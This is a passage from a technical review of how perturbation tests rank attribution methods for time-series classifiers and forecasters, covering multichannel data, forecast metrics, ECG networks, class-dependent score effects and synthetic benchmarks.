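The study treats these reversals as unpredictable, but the results for the local and global means follow a pattern. The average background contains the average reading at each time, which is almost exactly the local mean. If the data are centred on zero, the global mean equals the zero background. In both datasets, each background therefore scored better when the test's replacement values matched it. Ju, Zhang and colleagues had demonstrated the same advantage with text.

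This pattern supports averaging, since the local and global means favour opposite backgrounds and their biases partly cancel. But the remaining bias depends on which replacements a researcher includes. For the military press, the study chooses the average background because most of its measures agree on it, and adding zero as a fifth replacement could change that majority.

### Which network the results apply to

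The study concludes that noise training is key to consistent rankings, which limits InterpretTime to networks that noise doesn't harm. The limitation is well supported, because the study's preliminary experiments found that noise training made classifiers other than neural networks less accurate, and Serramazza and colleagues raise the same objection. They also point out that the approach can't be used on a classifier that has already been trained. The claim that noise training is key to consistent rankings is only an inference, because neither study ran its own experiments with noise training for comparison.

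Even when noise training doesn't reduce accuracy, it may change what a network relies on. A network that often has to classify series with most readings missing probably learns to use several pieces of evidence instead of one. Its score would then fall more slowly when the test removes the most important piece, and its attributions would look less compact than an ordinary network's.

This is a problem for someone who wants to apply the ranking of attribution methods to a network trained in the usual way, but not for someone who plans to use the noise-trained network, since the attributions and the test both concern that network. Two studies ranked the same six methods on artificial data of the same type. Sampled Shapley values came first and Integrated Gradients fourth for the noise-trained CNN of Turbé and colleagues, but the two methods swapped places for the ordinary ResNet of Serramazza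 and colleagues.

The two experiments also used different networks and replacement values, so noise training may not be the cause. Training the same network with and without noise, then comparing the rankings under the same perturbation method, would test this directly. Until someone does this, it is safer to evaluate an existing classifier with several perturbation methods and report each result separately, because an average can hide a reversal like the one in the military press data.

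## Multichannel series, forecasts and heart recordings, 2020 to 2026

A standard ECG has twelve leads, and a video of a weightlifter produces a separate curve for every joint. With data like these, researchers must choose whether to replace a reading in one channel or the readings in all channels at that moment. Forecasts raise a different problem, because they have no predicted class whose score should fall.

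### What counts as one feature

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) treats a series with $d$ channels and $L$ time steps as a grid of $d \times L$ readings, each with its own relevance score. Unlike the three colour channels of a photograph, which all contain necessary information, some channels in a time series often contribute nothing or even make classification harder. An attribution therefore has to find the right channel as well as the right moment. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, can't tell channels apart because it produces only one score per time step.

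The SHAP software in the 2023 study accepted only single-channel series, so the team tried two workarounds. The first joins the channels end to end, explains a classifier trained on the joined series, and splits the explanation back into channels. The second trains and explains a separate classifier for each channel. Joining the channels worked about as well as using a multichannel classifier, although it creates an artificial jump where one channel ends and the next begins.

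Separate classifiers are harder to justify, because they are not the multichannel classifier that needs explaining. They may also miss evidence that depends on several channels. In the military press data, for example, one class is an asymmetrical lift, which is hard to recognise from the left elbow alone.

### Chunks within each channel

In 2024, Serramazza and colleagues divided every channel into 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal chunks and computed one relevance score per chunk. With ten chunks, the eight channels of the military press data have 80 features instead of 1,288. All readings in a chunk share its score, so the perturbation test tends to overwrite them together.

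The table shows the effect on artificial data with eight channels of 500 readings each. It gives the area under the drop curve from InterpretTime, averaged over the replacements the team kept. Higher is better. ConvTran is a transformer for time series, and dResNet is a ResNet that receives the channels in several orders.

| Classifier | Shapley values, single readings | Random, single readings | Shapley values, chunks | Random, chunks |
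|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTran | 0.468 | 0.433 | 0.597 | 0.260 |
| MiniRocket | 0.421 | 0.402 | 0.674 | 0.255 |
| ResNet | 0.466 | 0.321 | 0.625 | 0.172 |
| dResNet | 0.416 | 0.391 | 0.657 | 0.172 |

Sampled Shapley values scored higher with chunks than with single readings on all four classifiers, and their computing time for MiniRocket fell from 17 hours to 20 minutes. The random scores also fell sharply. Random single readings probably damage every pattern a little, while random chunks leave most patterns intact, so an attribution can score higher just because it is scattered. Scores for chunks and single readings are therefore comparable only relative to their own random baselines. For example, feature ablation's score on ConvTran fell from 0.619 to 0.594 with chunks, but its lead over random grew from 0.186 to 0.334.

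The benefit was less clear on real data. For recordings of jumps, chunks lowered the score of Shapley values on ConvTran from 0.777 to 0.741, though they cut the computing time from five minutes to 17 seconds. The score also depended on the number of chunks. On the artificial data with ResNet, Shapley values scored 0.691 with 15 chunks per channel but 0.528 with 20.

Chunks that covered all channels at once gave poor results. This is unsurprising for the artificial data, where the class depends on 100 time steps in two of the eight channels, so even a perfectly placed chunk would contain three irrelevant readings for every relevant one.

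Chunks of unequal length create another problem, because the test needs a score for every reading. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compares eight ways of dividing a series and has to convert chunk scores into scores for individual readings. Suppose a chunk of 60 readings has a relevance of 0.6 and a chunk of 10 readings has 0.3. If every reading gets its chunk's score, the long chunk is perturbed first. If each chunk's score is divided by its length, each reading gets 0.01 in the long chunk and 0.03 in the short one, so the short chunk is perturbed first.

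Replacement values also need more care when channels have different units. The global mean used by Serramazza and colleagues is taken over all channels. If one channel records temperatures around 20 and another pressures around 1,000, the global mean is about 510, which is unrealistic for both. The team avoided this problem in the military press data by first centring each channel on zero.

Šimić and colleagues demonstrate their method on a three-channel classifier that uses signals from an accelerometer on the right wrist to distinguish epileptic seizures from walking, running and sawing. They keep the regions at 2.5% of the series length and use five perturbation methods: zero, Laplace, uniform noise, padding and Gaussian blur. Blur was one of the worst methods in their main experiment, but their weighting gives it little influence if it fails again. They leave out the random attribution,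 which fits their view that the Decaying Degradation Score needs no baseline.

Attributions can also show which channels to keep. Serramazza and colleagues averaged the scores within each of the 50 military press channels, kept the top eight and retrained the classifiers. ResNet's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.6%, while ConvTran's fell from 83.1% to 82.8%. Like ROAR, this method tests whether the channels are useful to a new classifier, not whether the original one relied on them.

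### When the output is a number

Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted the AOPC to forecasts. Let $F_\tau(X)$ be the forecast for $\tau$ steps ahead, based on a window $X$ of past readings, and let $X_{\setminus 1:k}$ be the same window after the replacement of the $k$ highest-ranked inputs. The area over the perturbation curve for regression, or AOPCR, is

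$$\mathrm{AOPCR}_\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(F_\tau(X) - \mathbb{E}\left[F_\tau(X_{\setminus 1:k})\right]\right).$$

The final score averages this over all forecast steps. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is needed because the replacement values are drawn at random from each feature's own distribution. The test repeats the draws until the average settles. If a forecast of 0.60 falls to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 after three replacements, the falls are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the AOPCR is their average, 0.15.

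A forecast can rightly rise or fall when the test replaces inputs, so Ozyegen and colleagues report two results. Replacing the inputs that have the most positive scores should lower the forecast and give a positive AOPCR, while replacing those that have the most negative scores should raise the forecast and give a negative AOPCR.

Their second measure, the ablation percentage threshold (APT), is the share of inputs that the test must replace before the forecast has changed by a chosen fraction $\alpha$. With $N$ inputs in the window, the version for a fall is

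$$\mathrm{APT}_\tau = \min\left\{\frac{k}{N} : F_\tau(X_{\setminus 1:k}) < (1-\alpha)\,F_\tau(X)\right\}.$$

Lower is better, and a forecast that never crosses the threshold counts as 100%. (The published formula has a single inequality, which works for a fall if $\alpha$ is negative. For a rise, the inequality has to point the other way.)

Ozyegen and colleagues set $K$ to 10 and the threshold to 10%. They used the previous 168 hours to forecast household electricity use and the previous 30 days to forecast sales at Rossmann drug stores. The table shows their results for an LSTM. "Omission" is feature ablation that fills in the mean of either the current window (local) or the whole series (global). Each cell gives the result for the most positive inputs, then for the most negative.

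| Attribution method | Electricity, AOPCR | Electricity, APT | Rossmann, AOPCR | Rossmann, APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.114 / −0.142 | 14.1% / 13.0% | 0.095 / −0.098 | 11.7% / 24.8% |
| Omission, global mean | 0.086 / −0.138 | 13.0% / 11.4% | 0.085 / −0.097 | 9.3% / 20.4% |
| Omission, local mean | 0.069 / −0.079 | 13.2% / 17.7% | 0.070 / −0.080 | 16.0% / 27.3% |
| Random | 0.000 / 0.000 | 52.3% / 50.8% | 0.000 / 0.000 | 36.2% / 46.0% |

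SHAP has the best AOPCR, but omission with the global mean has the best APT. AOPCR covers only ten inputs, about 1% of an electricity window and 3% of a Rossmann window, while APT depends on a much longer stretch of the ranking. Because ten inputs are a different share of each window, AOPCR values from the two datasets aren't comparable.

Ozyegen and colleagues conclude that the global mean is a better fill value for omission than the local mean. One reason may be that some inputs, such as the store number, stay constant throughout a window. Their local mean equals their actual value, so replacing them with it changes nothing, and omission gives them a relevance of zero even if the forecast depends on them heavily. The global mean may also do better because the test, too, draws its replacements from the whole dataset.

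The APT has its own weakness, a relative threshold. A forecast of 0.80 has to change by 0.08, but a forecast of 0.02 has to change by only 0.002, which almost any replacement could cause. An absolute threshold would avoid this problem.

The zeros for the random ranking are also a little misleading. Random replacements do change the forecasts, as the APT shows, but some raise them and others lower them, so the average change is close to zero.

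### Inputs that push in opposite directions

Classifiers have the same problem when an attribution method ranks inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. *TIMING* argues that removing such inputs together can hide their importance.

Suppose a classifier predicts a series's class with probability 0.6. Reading A raises this probability by 0.3 and reading B lowers it by 0.3. If the test removes both at once, the probability stays at 0.6, and the two most important readings appear irrelevant. Two minor readings that each raise the probability by 0.05 would appear more important, because removing both lowers it to 0.5.

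*TIMING* therefore proposes the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which removes readings one at a time and adds up the size of every change:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\right\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked readings, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. Removing A lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, and then removing B returns it to 0.6. In a two-class problem, the other class's probability changes by the same amounts, so the CPD is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. For the two minor readings, the CPD is only 0.2. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-ranked readings first and should be small.

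The choice of measure reversed the results on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records used here to predict whether patients would die. Extrmask, in the table below, learns which readings to mask.

| Attribution method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% (lower is better) | CPD after 50 removals (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
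| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

The two rows for Integrated Gradients use the same attribution method but rank its scores differently. Ranking by signed score first removes only evidence for the predicted class, so more predictions flip. Ranking by absolute score also removes evidence against that class, which partly cancels the effect. This is good evidence that a method can look bad because of how the test handles signs.

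TIMING is a version of Integrated Gradients that keeps random segments of the series at their real values along the path from the baseline. Its lead on MIMIC-III is about the size of the standard error, but on a dataset of boiler readings it scored 1.578, against 0.752 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

CPD for a single $K$ is a poor measure of compactness. If every removal lowers the score, the individual changes add up to the total fall, whether most of it happened at the first removal or the fiftieth. Reporting CPD for several values of $K$ helps.

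*TIMING* also warns that alternating between positive and negative readings when removing them can inflate the CPD. Suppose four readings contribute +3, +3, −3 and −3 to a two-class network's output before the softmax, so that the probability is 0.5. All four are equally important, so any order is correct. Removing both positive readings first changes the probability to 0.047, 0.002, 0.047 and back to 0.5, for a CPD of 1.99. Alternating changes it to 0.047, 0.5, 0.047 and 0.5, for a CPD of 3.62. *TIMING* advises researchers not to use the signs to choose the order, but an attribution could still produce an alternating order by chance.

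### Twelve attribution methods on 90 ECG networks

ECGs are a natural test case because doctors already know which waves matter for many diagnoses, and heartbeats are similar enough to average. In *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models* (2024), Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa used such averages as replacement values. They moved each reading in a single-lead heartbeat towards the typical beat of the same or opposite class, in proportion to the reading's relevance. They preferred this approach because it separated the attribution methods more clearly. But clearer separation doesn't mean that the ranking is right, and moving a heartbeat towards the opposite class adds evidence for that class as well as removing evidence for the original one.

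In a much larger study, *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, on 871,273 ECGs from a hospital in Utrecht. Each input was a representative heartbeat in eight leads. They compared twelve attribution methods on a test set of 1,351 ECGs.

They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen ECG with the diagnosis a higher score than a randomly chosen ECG without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the networks started above 0.95. They then replaced the 1% of readings with the largest absolute relevance, then the next 1%, and so on up to 30% of the input.

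| Attribution method | AUROC after replacing 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, gradient times input, gradients | about 0.65 |
| Most others | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Arends and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's heatmaps have a weaker connection to what the networks rely on. The replacement values make that conclusion hard to judge. The study adapts ROAD, filling each gap by linear interpolation between neighbouring readings and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. A figure caption describes the noise as multiplied instead, which would distort the signal differently. Arends and colleagues present ROAD as an improvement on MoRF and LeRF, but those are orders of removal, and ROAD works with either. Their own test uses MoRF.

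The main article reports no LeRF run and no random ranking. Most of the methods would be no better than chance if random replacements had also cut the AUROC to 0.75, but even Grad-CAM would be better than chance if they had left it at 0.95. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which introduces a multichannel classifier with built-in attributions, does include a random ranking among its nine baselines.

AUROC is also a less direct measure than the class score. If replacements lower the scores of all ECGs by similar amounts, the ranking of the ECGs doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either. *TIMING* raises a related objection to performance measures that need true labels. If a network relies on a misleading pattern, removing that pattern can improve its performance, which makes a correct attribution look bad.

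### Why Grad-CAM did so badly

Grad-CAM was one of the best methods for convolutional networks in the experiments of Šimić and colleagues. Its average rank was 1.5 out of 12 on both of their fetal ECG datasets, so heart recordings alone can't explain why Arends and colleagues got a different result. That result has some precedent, since Arends and colleagues cite an earlier perturbation study of ECGs in which class activation mapping often performed poorly.

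One possible explanation is that the Utrecht test favours methods that select scattered readings. Grad-CAM marks broad stretches of a heartbeat, while gradient methods can pick isolated readings throughout it. Noise added at many separate points could disturb every wave, whereas noise added where Grad-CAM marks would affect only a few stretches. Šimić and colleagues replaced whole regions, which suits Grad-CAM's blurry heatmaps better.

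The random baselines of Serramazza and colleagues only partly support this explanation. Scattered replacements did far more damage than chunks on their artificial data, but on 12-lead ECGs the two scored almost the same with ResNet, at 0.173 and 0.164. Their replacement values were different, so the ECG result doesn't rule out the explanation.

The eight leads may also matter. If Grad-CAM gives all leads the same score at each time step, as class activation mapping does, it can't single out the leads the network uses. This limitation doesn't matter for the single-channel series of Šimić and colleagues. However, replacing 30% of the time steps in every lead should still remove a short decisive wave if Grad-CAM ranks it near the top.

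Grad-CAM's heatmaps may also have been too coarse. The Utrecht networks halve the length of the signal every two layers, so a late layer has very few positions to cover a heartbeat. Agreement between heatmaps from networks trained on the same data also varied more for Grad-CAM than for any other method. None of these explanations has been tested directly, and more than one could be true.

SmoothGrad's first place should be treated with similar caution, because its resemblance to the test may have given it an advantage. On a smooth stretch of an ECG, interpolation almost restores an isolated reading, so the main change is the added noise. SmoothGrad also adds noise, which makes it good at finding readings where small disturbances affect the output.

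Another experiment by Arends and colleagues adds to this doubt. They replaced the weights of an atrial fibrillation network with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. For most methods the correlation fell to nearly zero, but for SmoothGrad, plain gradients and guided backpropagation some correlation remained even when all the weights were random. SmoothGrad's heatmaps therefore depend partly on something other than what the network has learned, even though it had the best perturbation result.

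## Scores that hold for one class and not another, 2025

A perturbation score for a dataset is usually an average over all the series in the test set. In February 2025, Baer and colleagues split that average by class and found that attributions could score well for one class and close to zero for another. They call this a class-dependent perturbation effect. A low score for one class could mean that its attributions are bad, or that the test can't work for that class however good the attributions are.

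The effect could explain a result from Schlegel and Keim's test on FordA, which has two classes. For most attribution methods, the number of series whose predicted class flipped was about the size of one class.

### Splitting the degradation score by class

Baer and colleagues trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks on FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices. They drew 300 test series from each class, for a total of 600 per two-class dataset and 2,100 for ElectricDevices. Equal numbers matter most for Wafer, whose classes are badly imbalanced. They computed attributions for the predicted class with gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and feature occlusion.

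The test replaced 2% of the readings at a time, up to half of the series, in both MoRF and LeRF order. For an engine recording of 500 readings, that means 25 steps of ten readings. The degradation score was calculated from the two resulting curves.

They used six perturbation methods from earlier studies:

- zero;
- the local mean, which averages a reading with those just before it, over a window of 10% of the series;
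- Gaussian noise with the mean and spread of the series;
- uniform noise between the lowest and highest readings of the series;
- opposite, which changes the sign of each reading;
- inverse, which subtracts each reading from the highest one in the series.

They also tried nine constants, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. In a standardised series, −2 is an unusually low reading and 2 is an unusually high one.

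Without the split by class, the results looked much like those of earlier studies. Perturbing with zero or the local mean often gave the highest scores, although Gaussian noise sometimes did better, as with InceptionTime on FordB and Wafer. Zero and the local mean may be nearly the same test on engine noise, which swings quickly around zero and so averages close to zero over 50 readings. Feature occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP were the best attribution methods, while plain gradients often scored around zero or below.

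### The class-adjusted degradation score

To make class differences visible in a single number, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c(\alpha) = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha\,\Delta$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}$ is the average over all series, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). For two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their average scores:

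$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\right|$$

Suppose an attribution method scores 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Its average of 0.5 looks reasonable, even though its ranking for the second class is no better than random. Subtracting the full penalty, which is also 0.5, gives a class-adjusted score of 0.

That is exactly the score of the worse class, and the same happens whenever the two classes have equal numbers of series. If the better class scores $a$ and the worse one $b$, then

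$$\mathrm{DS}_c(1) = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{a-b}{2} = b.$$

A weaker penalty gives a weighted average of the two, $\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,a + \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,b$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the worse class has three quarters of the weight.

Baer and colleagues used the full penalty, which lowered the score from 0.205 to −0.001 on FordA with InceptionTime, zero replacement and feature occlusion. One class therefore scored about 0 and the other must have scored about 0.41, so the average of 0.205 doesn't represent either class.

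They also report that the perturbation methods with the highest averages often had the largest class differences. This is partly arithmetic, because if one class scores 0, both the average and the penalty are half the other class's score, and a method can raise its average only by widening the gap. The more informative result is that the worse class stayed close to 0 even when the average was high.

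### Replacement with constants from −2 to 2

The constants show whether zero was just an unlucky choice. The table gives class-adjusted scores for feature occlusion on InceptionTime. For the three two-class datasets, each number is roughly the score of the worse class.

| Constant | FordA | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.083 | −0.056 | −0.374 | −0.114 |
| −1 | −0.091 | −0.076 | −0.337 | −0.021 |
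| 0 | −0.001 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.030 | −0.005 |

None of these constants works well for both classes of a two-class dataset. The highest score on such a dataset is 0.056, on Wafer. ElectricDevices looks much better, but it has seven classes, which changes how the penalty behaves.

The best constant also depends on the network. On ElectricDevices, feature occlusion scored highest with a constant of 0 on InceptionTime, but with a constant of 0.5 on ResNet, where it scored 0.269. Baer and colleagues conclude that how well a replacement value works may depend on what a network has learned, and that researchers may need to choose values separately for each dataset. Šimić and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of perturbation methods.

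Wafer had negative scores, including −0.423 when points were replaced with a constant of −1.5. In at least one class, therefore, replacing the lowest-ranked points harmed the model's predictions far more than replacing the highest-ranked ones. The attributions may still be correct, because the decisive readings may already be close to −1.5. Replacing them would then hardly change the series, while replacing other readings with −1.5 would change it a lot.

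Šimić and colleagues found that enormous negative values did very well on Wafer. A reversal in Wafer's larger class could also explain this result, since their Consistency-Magnitude-Index (CMI) gives higher scores to consistent reversals. However, they used different networks and much more extreme values.

### When the replacement already looks like one class

Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers learn to associate certain replacement values with certain classes. Their explanation is easiest to follow with made-up numbers:

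1. A classifier receives a flat line of zeros and gives it a probability of 0.98 for class 0.
2. The test takes a series that the classifier assigns to class 0 with a probability of 0.95 and gradually fills it with zeros. By the end, the probability has risen to 0.98, whatever the order of replacement.
3. If the probability also stays high along the way, the MoRF and LeRF curves are almost identical. The degradation score is then about 0 for a correct attribution, a random one and a reversed one.
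4. The test then takes a series from class 1, also with a probability of 0.95. Filling it with zeros lowers the probability of class 1 to 0.02. The score has to fall at some point, and a good ranking makes it fall early. The degradation score might be 0.4.
5. The average over the two classes is 0.2, which is close to the result for FordA.

The third step assumes that the probability of class 0 doesn't dip during the replacement, but the flat line fixes only the end of the curve. A half-filled series contains jumps where the real readings stop and the zeros begin, and the classifier might treat these jumps as evidence for class 1. The probability of class 0 could then dip partway through, and the order of replacement would matter. The experiment also stopped at half of the series, so it never reached the flat line. A low score for class 0 is therefore likely when the classifier assigns the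 flat line to that class, but it isn't guaranteed.

Still, the explanation fits the results for constant values. A two-class classifier assigns every flat line to one class or the other, unless it scores both equally. Every constant should therefore fail for one of the two classes, and on FordA all of them did.

Baer and colleagues present the learned bias as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the effect may partly result from how they trained their networks. They tested only two kinds of network, both convolutional.

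### Classes that need different numbers of readings

In July 2025, Šimić and colleagues also reported a class difference on FordA, but explained it differently. They calculated separate scores for engines with and without the fault, using five ResNets and regions covering 2.5% of the series. For each perturbation method, they took the highest CMI any attribution method reached. These scores were much higher for the class "Symptom" than for "No Symptom".

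They attribute this difference to the network needing fewer time points to recognise a symptom than to conclude that there is none. On this view, the test works for both classes, and the gap between their scores reflects a real difference in compactness.

A simple calculation shows how large that difference could be. Suppose a series has 50 regions of equal length, the network relies equally on some of them, and the attribution ranks those regions first. The test replaces one region per step and stops after 25, as in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

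| Regions the network relies on | Degradation score of a perfect ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.00 |

The number of relevant readings can therefore create a large gap between classes. But it produces a score near 0 only if the network relies about equally on almost the whole series. That isn't absurd for "No Symptom", since a network may have to check an entire recording before it can rule out a fault. It is a much stronger claim, though, than that one class needs more readings than the other, and the near-zero scores of Baer and colleagues would require it. (With ResNet, the kind of network that Šimić's team used for this comparison, zero replacement and feature occlusion also gave a class-adjusted score of only 0.005 on FordA.)

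Šimić and colleagues also found that the perturbation methods ranked differently for the two classes. A class that depends on more readings should score lower with most replacement values, but that doesn't obviously explain why a different value would work best for it. They suggest that the network detects each class by a different kind of pattern, so different replacements are needed to remove it. This is close to the view of Baer and colleagues, and both explanations could be partly right.

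FordA is a poor dataset for choosing between the two explanations because both predict the steep MoRF curve for "Symptom". Šimić's team attributes the curve to the small number of relevant readings. But if zeros or noise erase the sign of a fault, the network will probably classify the engine as fault-free, so a learned bias would also favour "No Symptom" and give that class the lower score.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

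The explanations differ on what should happen when the replacement value changes. A learned bias depends on which class the replacement resembles, but the number of readings a network needs should stay roughly the same.

Researchers could first fill entire series with each constant or kind of noise and record which class the network predicts, which requires no attributions. They would then choose some replacements that the network classifies as "No Symptom" and some that it classifies as "Symptom", and run the usual test with both, keeping the network and the attributions the same.

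| Explanation | Replacement looks like "No Symptom" | Replacement looks like "Symptom" |
|---|---|---|
| Learned bias | "No Symptom" scores near 0 | "Symptom" scores near 0 |
| "Symptom" needs fewer readings | "No Symptom" scores lower | "No Symptom" still scores lower |

The network might classify every constant and every kind of noise as "No Symptom", much as Schlegel and Keim suspected their own networks did. In that case, researchers could use readings copied from real "Symptom" series. This would add evidence for a fault as well as remove evidence against it, so they would have to compare the scores with those of a random ranking.

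The shapes of the perturbation curves provide another clue, which the degradation score discards. If a network relies equally on all 50 regions, both curves fall steadily and reach half their original height after 25 steps. If the replacement supports the prediction, both curves stay high. The gap between the curves is 0 in both cases, so the score is the same.

High curves alone don't establish a learned bias, because a recording may contain many copies of the same evidence, any one of which is enough for the prediction. Both curves would then stay high until nearly all the copies had been replaced. Continuing the test past the halfway point should distinguish the two cases. The score should eventually fall if the evidence is repeated, but it should still be high after the whole series has been replaced if the replacement resembles the predicted class.

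Comparing the same network trained with and without noise would help here too. If noise appears equally often in both classes during training, the network is less likely to associate it with either, so a learned bias should shrink.

Artificial data give researchers more control. In June 2025, for example, Baer and colleagues made the classes differ only in the length or only in the height of a planted feature.

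### What the penalty can hide

With more than two classes, the penalty averages the differences over all pairs of classes. If there are $C$ classes,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_i - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_j\right|.$$

When classes are equal in size and the full penalty applies, the class-adjusted score is found by taking the lower score in each pair of classes and averaging over all pairs. With two classes, this is the lower of the two scores. With many classes, one failed class affects only the pairs that include it.

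The next table shows what happens if an attribution method scores 0 for one class and 1 for all the others.

| Number of classes | Average score | Class-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 42 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The penalty is therefore almost zero on a dataset with many classes, such as the fetal ECGs with 42, even if the test fails completely for one class.

The ElectricDevices results are compatible with very different class scores. With local-mean replacement, one of the scores that Baer and colleagues report fell from 0.290 to 0.229, a penalty of 0.061 that is small compared with the collapse on FordA. The seven classes could be evenly spaced between 0.15 and 0.43, so that the attribution works to some extent for all of them, or six classes could score 0.35 while the seventh scores −0.08.

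A learned bias would produce something like the second pattern. A replacement that resembles one class makes the test fail for that class but not for the other six. If those six have equal scores, the class-adjusted score is five sixths of the average, or 0.242, close to the actual 0.229. The small penalty is therefore not evidence that the effect is weaker on ElectricDevices than on FordA.

These figures are approximate because they assume equally large classes. The sample has 300 series from each true class, but every curve follows the predicted class, and the networks misclassify nearly 30% of ElectricDevices.

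A more serious problem arises when researchers apply the formula to a test set with unequal classes. Baer and colleagues recommend the penalty especially for imbalanced data, but there the class-adjusted score no longer equals the worse class's score. Suppose one class of Wafer scores 0.6 and the other 0, with the classes in their original proportions of 89% and 11%. If the larger class scores 0.6, the average is 0.535 and the class-adjusted score is 0.235. If the smaller class scores 0.6, the average is 0.065 and the class-adjusted score is −0.235, which is lower than either class's score. Giving each class equal weight in the average would fix this, as would drawing equal numbers from each class, which Baer and colleagues did in their own experiment.

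The penalty is also a poor way to rank attribution methods when a replacement can't test one of the classes. On FordA with InceptionTime and zeros as the replacement, the class-adjusted scores were −0.001 for feature occlusion, 0.000 for Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, and 0.001 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad ranks first, by a margin far too small to be meaningful. The adjusted scores also hide the results for the class where the test did work, on which feature occlusion scored about 0.41.

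The class-adjusted score is more useful as a warning. If it is much lower than the ordinary average, something differs between the classes, but the drop does not show whether the attributions, the replacement value or the network is responsible. Reporting the score for each class gives more information without extra computation, and Baer and colleagues also recommend this kind of breakdown.

They also suggest testing each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. They argue that an attribution may be sound if at least one replacement confirms its effect, even if the others fail. This follows from their explanation, since a replacement that resembles the predicted class can't reveal much about the ranking. But a random ranking can easily pass this test. It has roughly an even chance of a positive degradation score with any one replacement, so with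 six independent replacements it would get at least one positive score about 98% of the time. Replacements such as zero and the local mean are far from independent, which lowers that figure, but researchers would still need to check how often random rankings pass.

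## Do perturbation scores agree with known answers and with human understanding?

A low perturbation score on real recordings may come from a bad attribution or a bad test. Artificial series with a planted feature help tell the two apart, because researchers can check whether the attributions with good perturbation scores are the ones that highlight that feature.

### Seventy datasets with planted blocks

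Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built 70 artificial datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). Each example is a grid of 50 channels by 50 time steps, filled with noise or values from another random process. In most of the datasets, they added 1 to the readings in one block of the grid for the first class and subtracted 1 for the second. The block covers more than 35% of the grid in the easiest layouts and less than 5% in the hardest.

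The team tested ten attribution methods on four kinds of network, all at least 95% accurate. If $T$ is the set of top-ranked readings, $B$ the planted block and $r_i$ the relevance of reading $i$, their two measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T \cap B} r_i}{\sum_{i \in T} r_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T \cap B} r_i}{\sum_{i \in B} r_i}.$$

They also ran a perturbation test, replacing the top-ranked readings with new draws from the process that had generated the data and recording how fast accuracy fell. Ismail and colleagues argue that this avoids distribution shift. It does reduce the shift, but the networks never saw a half-erased block in training.

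Most attribution methods found the right time steps but marked nearly every channel at those steps. The perturbation test was also a poor guide to which methods had found the block, since the methods that made accuracy fall fastest usually had the lowest precision and recall.

The table shows this for a convolutional network on two of the layouts. "Rescaled gradients" is the team's own method, which scores time steps and channels separately, then multiplies the two scores.

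| Attribution method | Fixed block: precision–recall area (higher is better) | Fixed block: accuracy area (lower is better) | Moving block: precision–recall area | Moving block: accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| Rescaled gradients | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

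With the fixed block, the two measures rank the first three methods in opposite orders, but both rank rescaled gradients first in both layouts.

### Two classes that differ only in height or length

In June 2025, Baer and colleagues used the same idea to investigate the class differences they had found on real data. They made eight datasets of single-channel series, each 150 time steps long. Every series is random noise with one feature (a level shift, pulse, sine wave or rising trend) added at a random position.

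Both classes contain the same kind of feature. In four datasets, it lasts 60 steps in both classes but is twice as high in class 1. In the other four, it has the same height in both classes but lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

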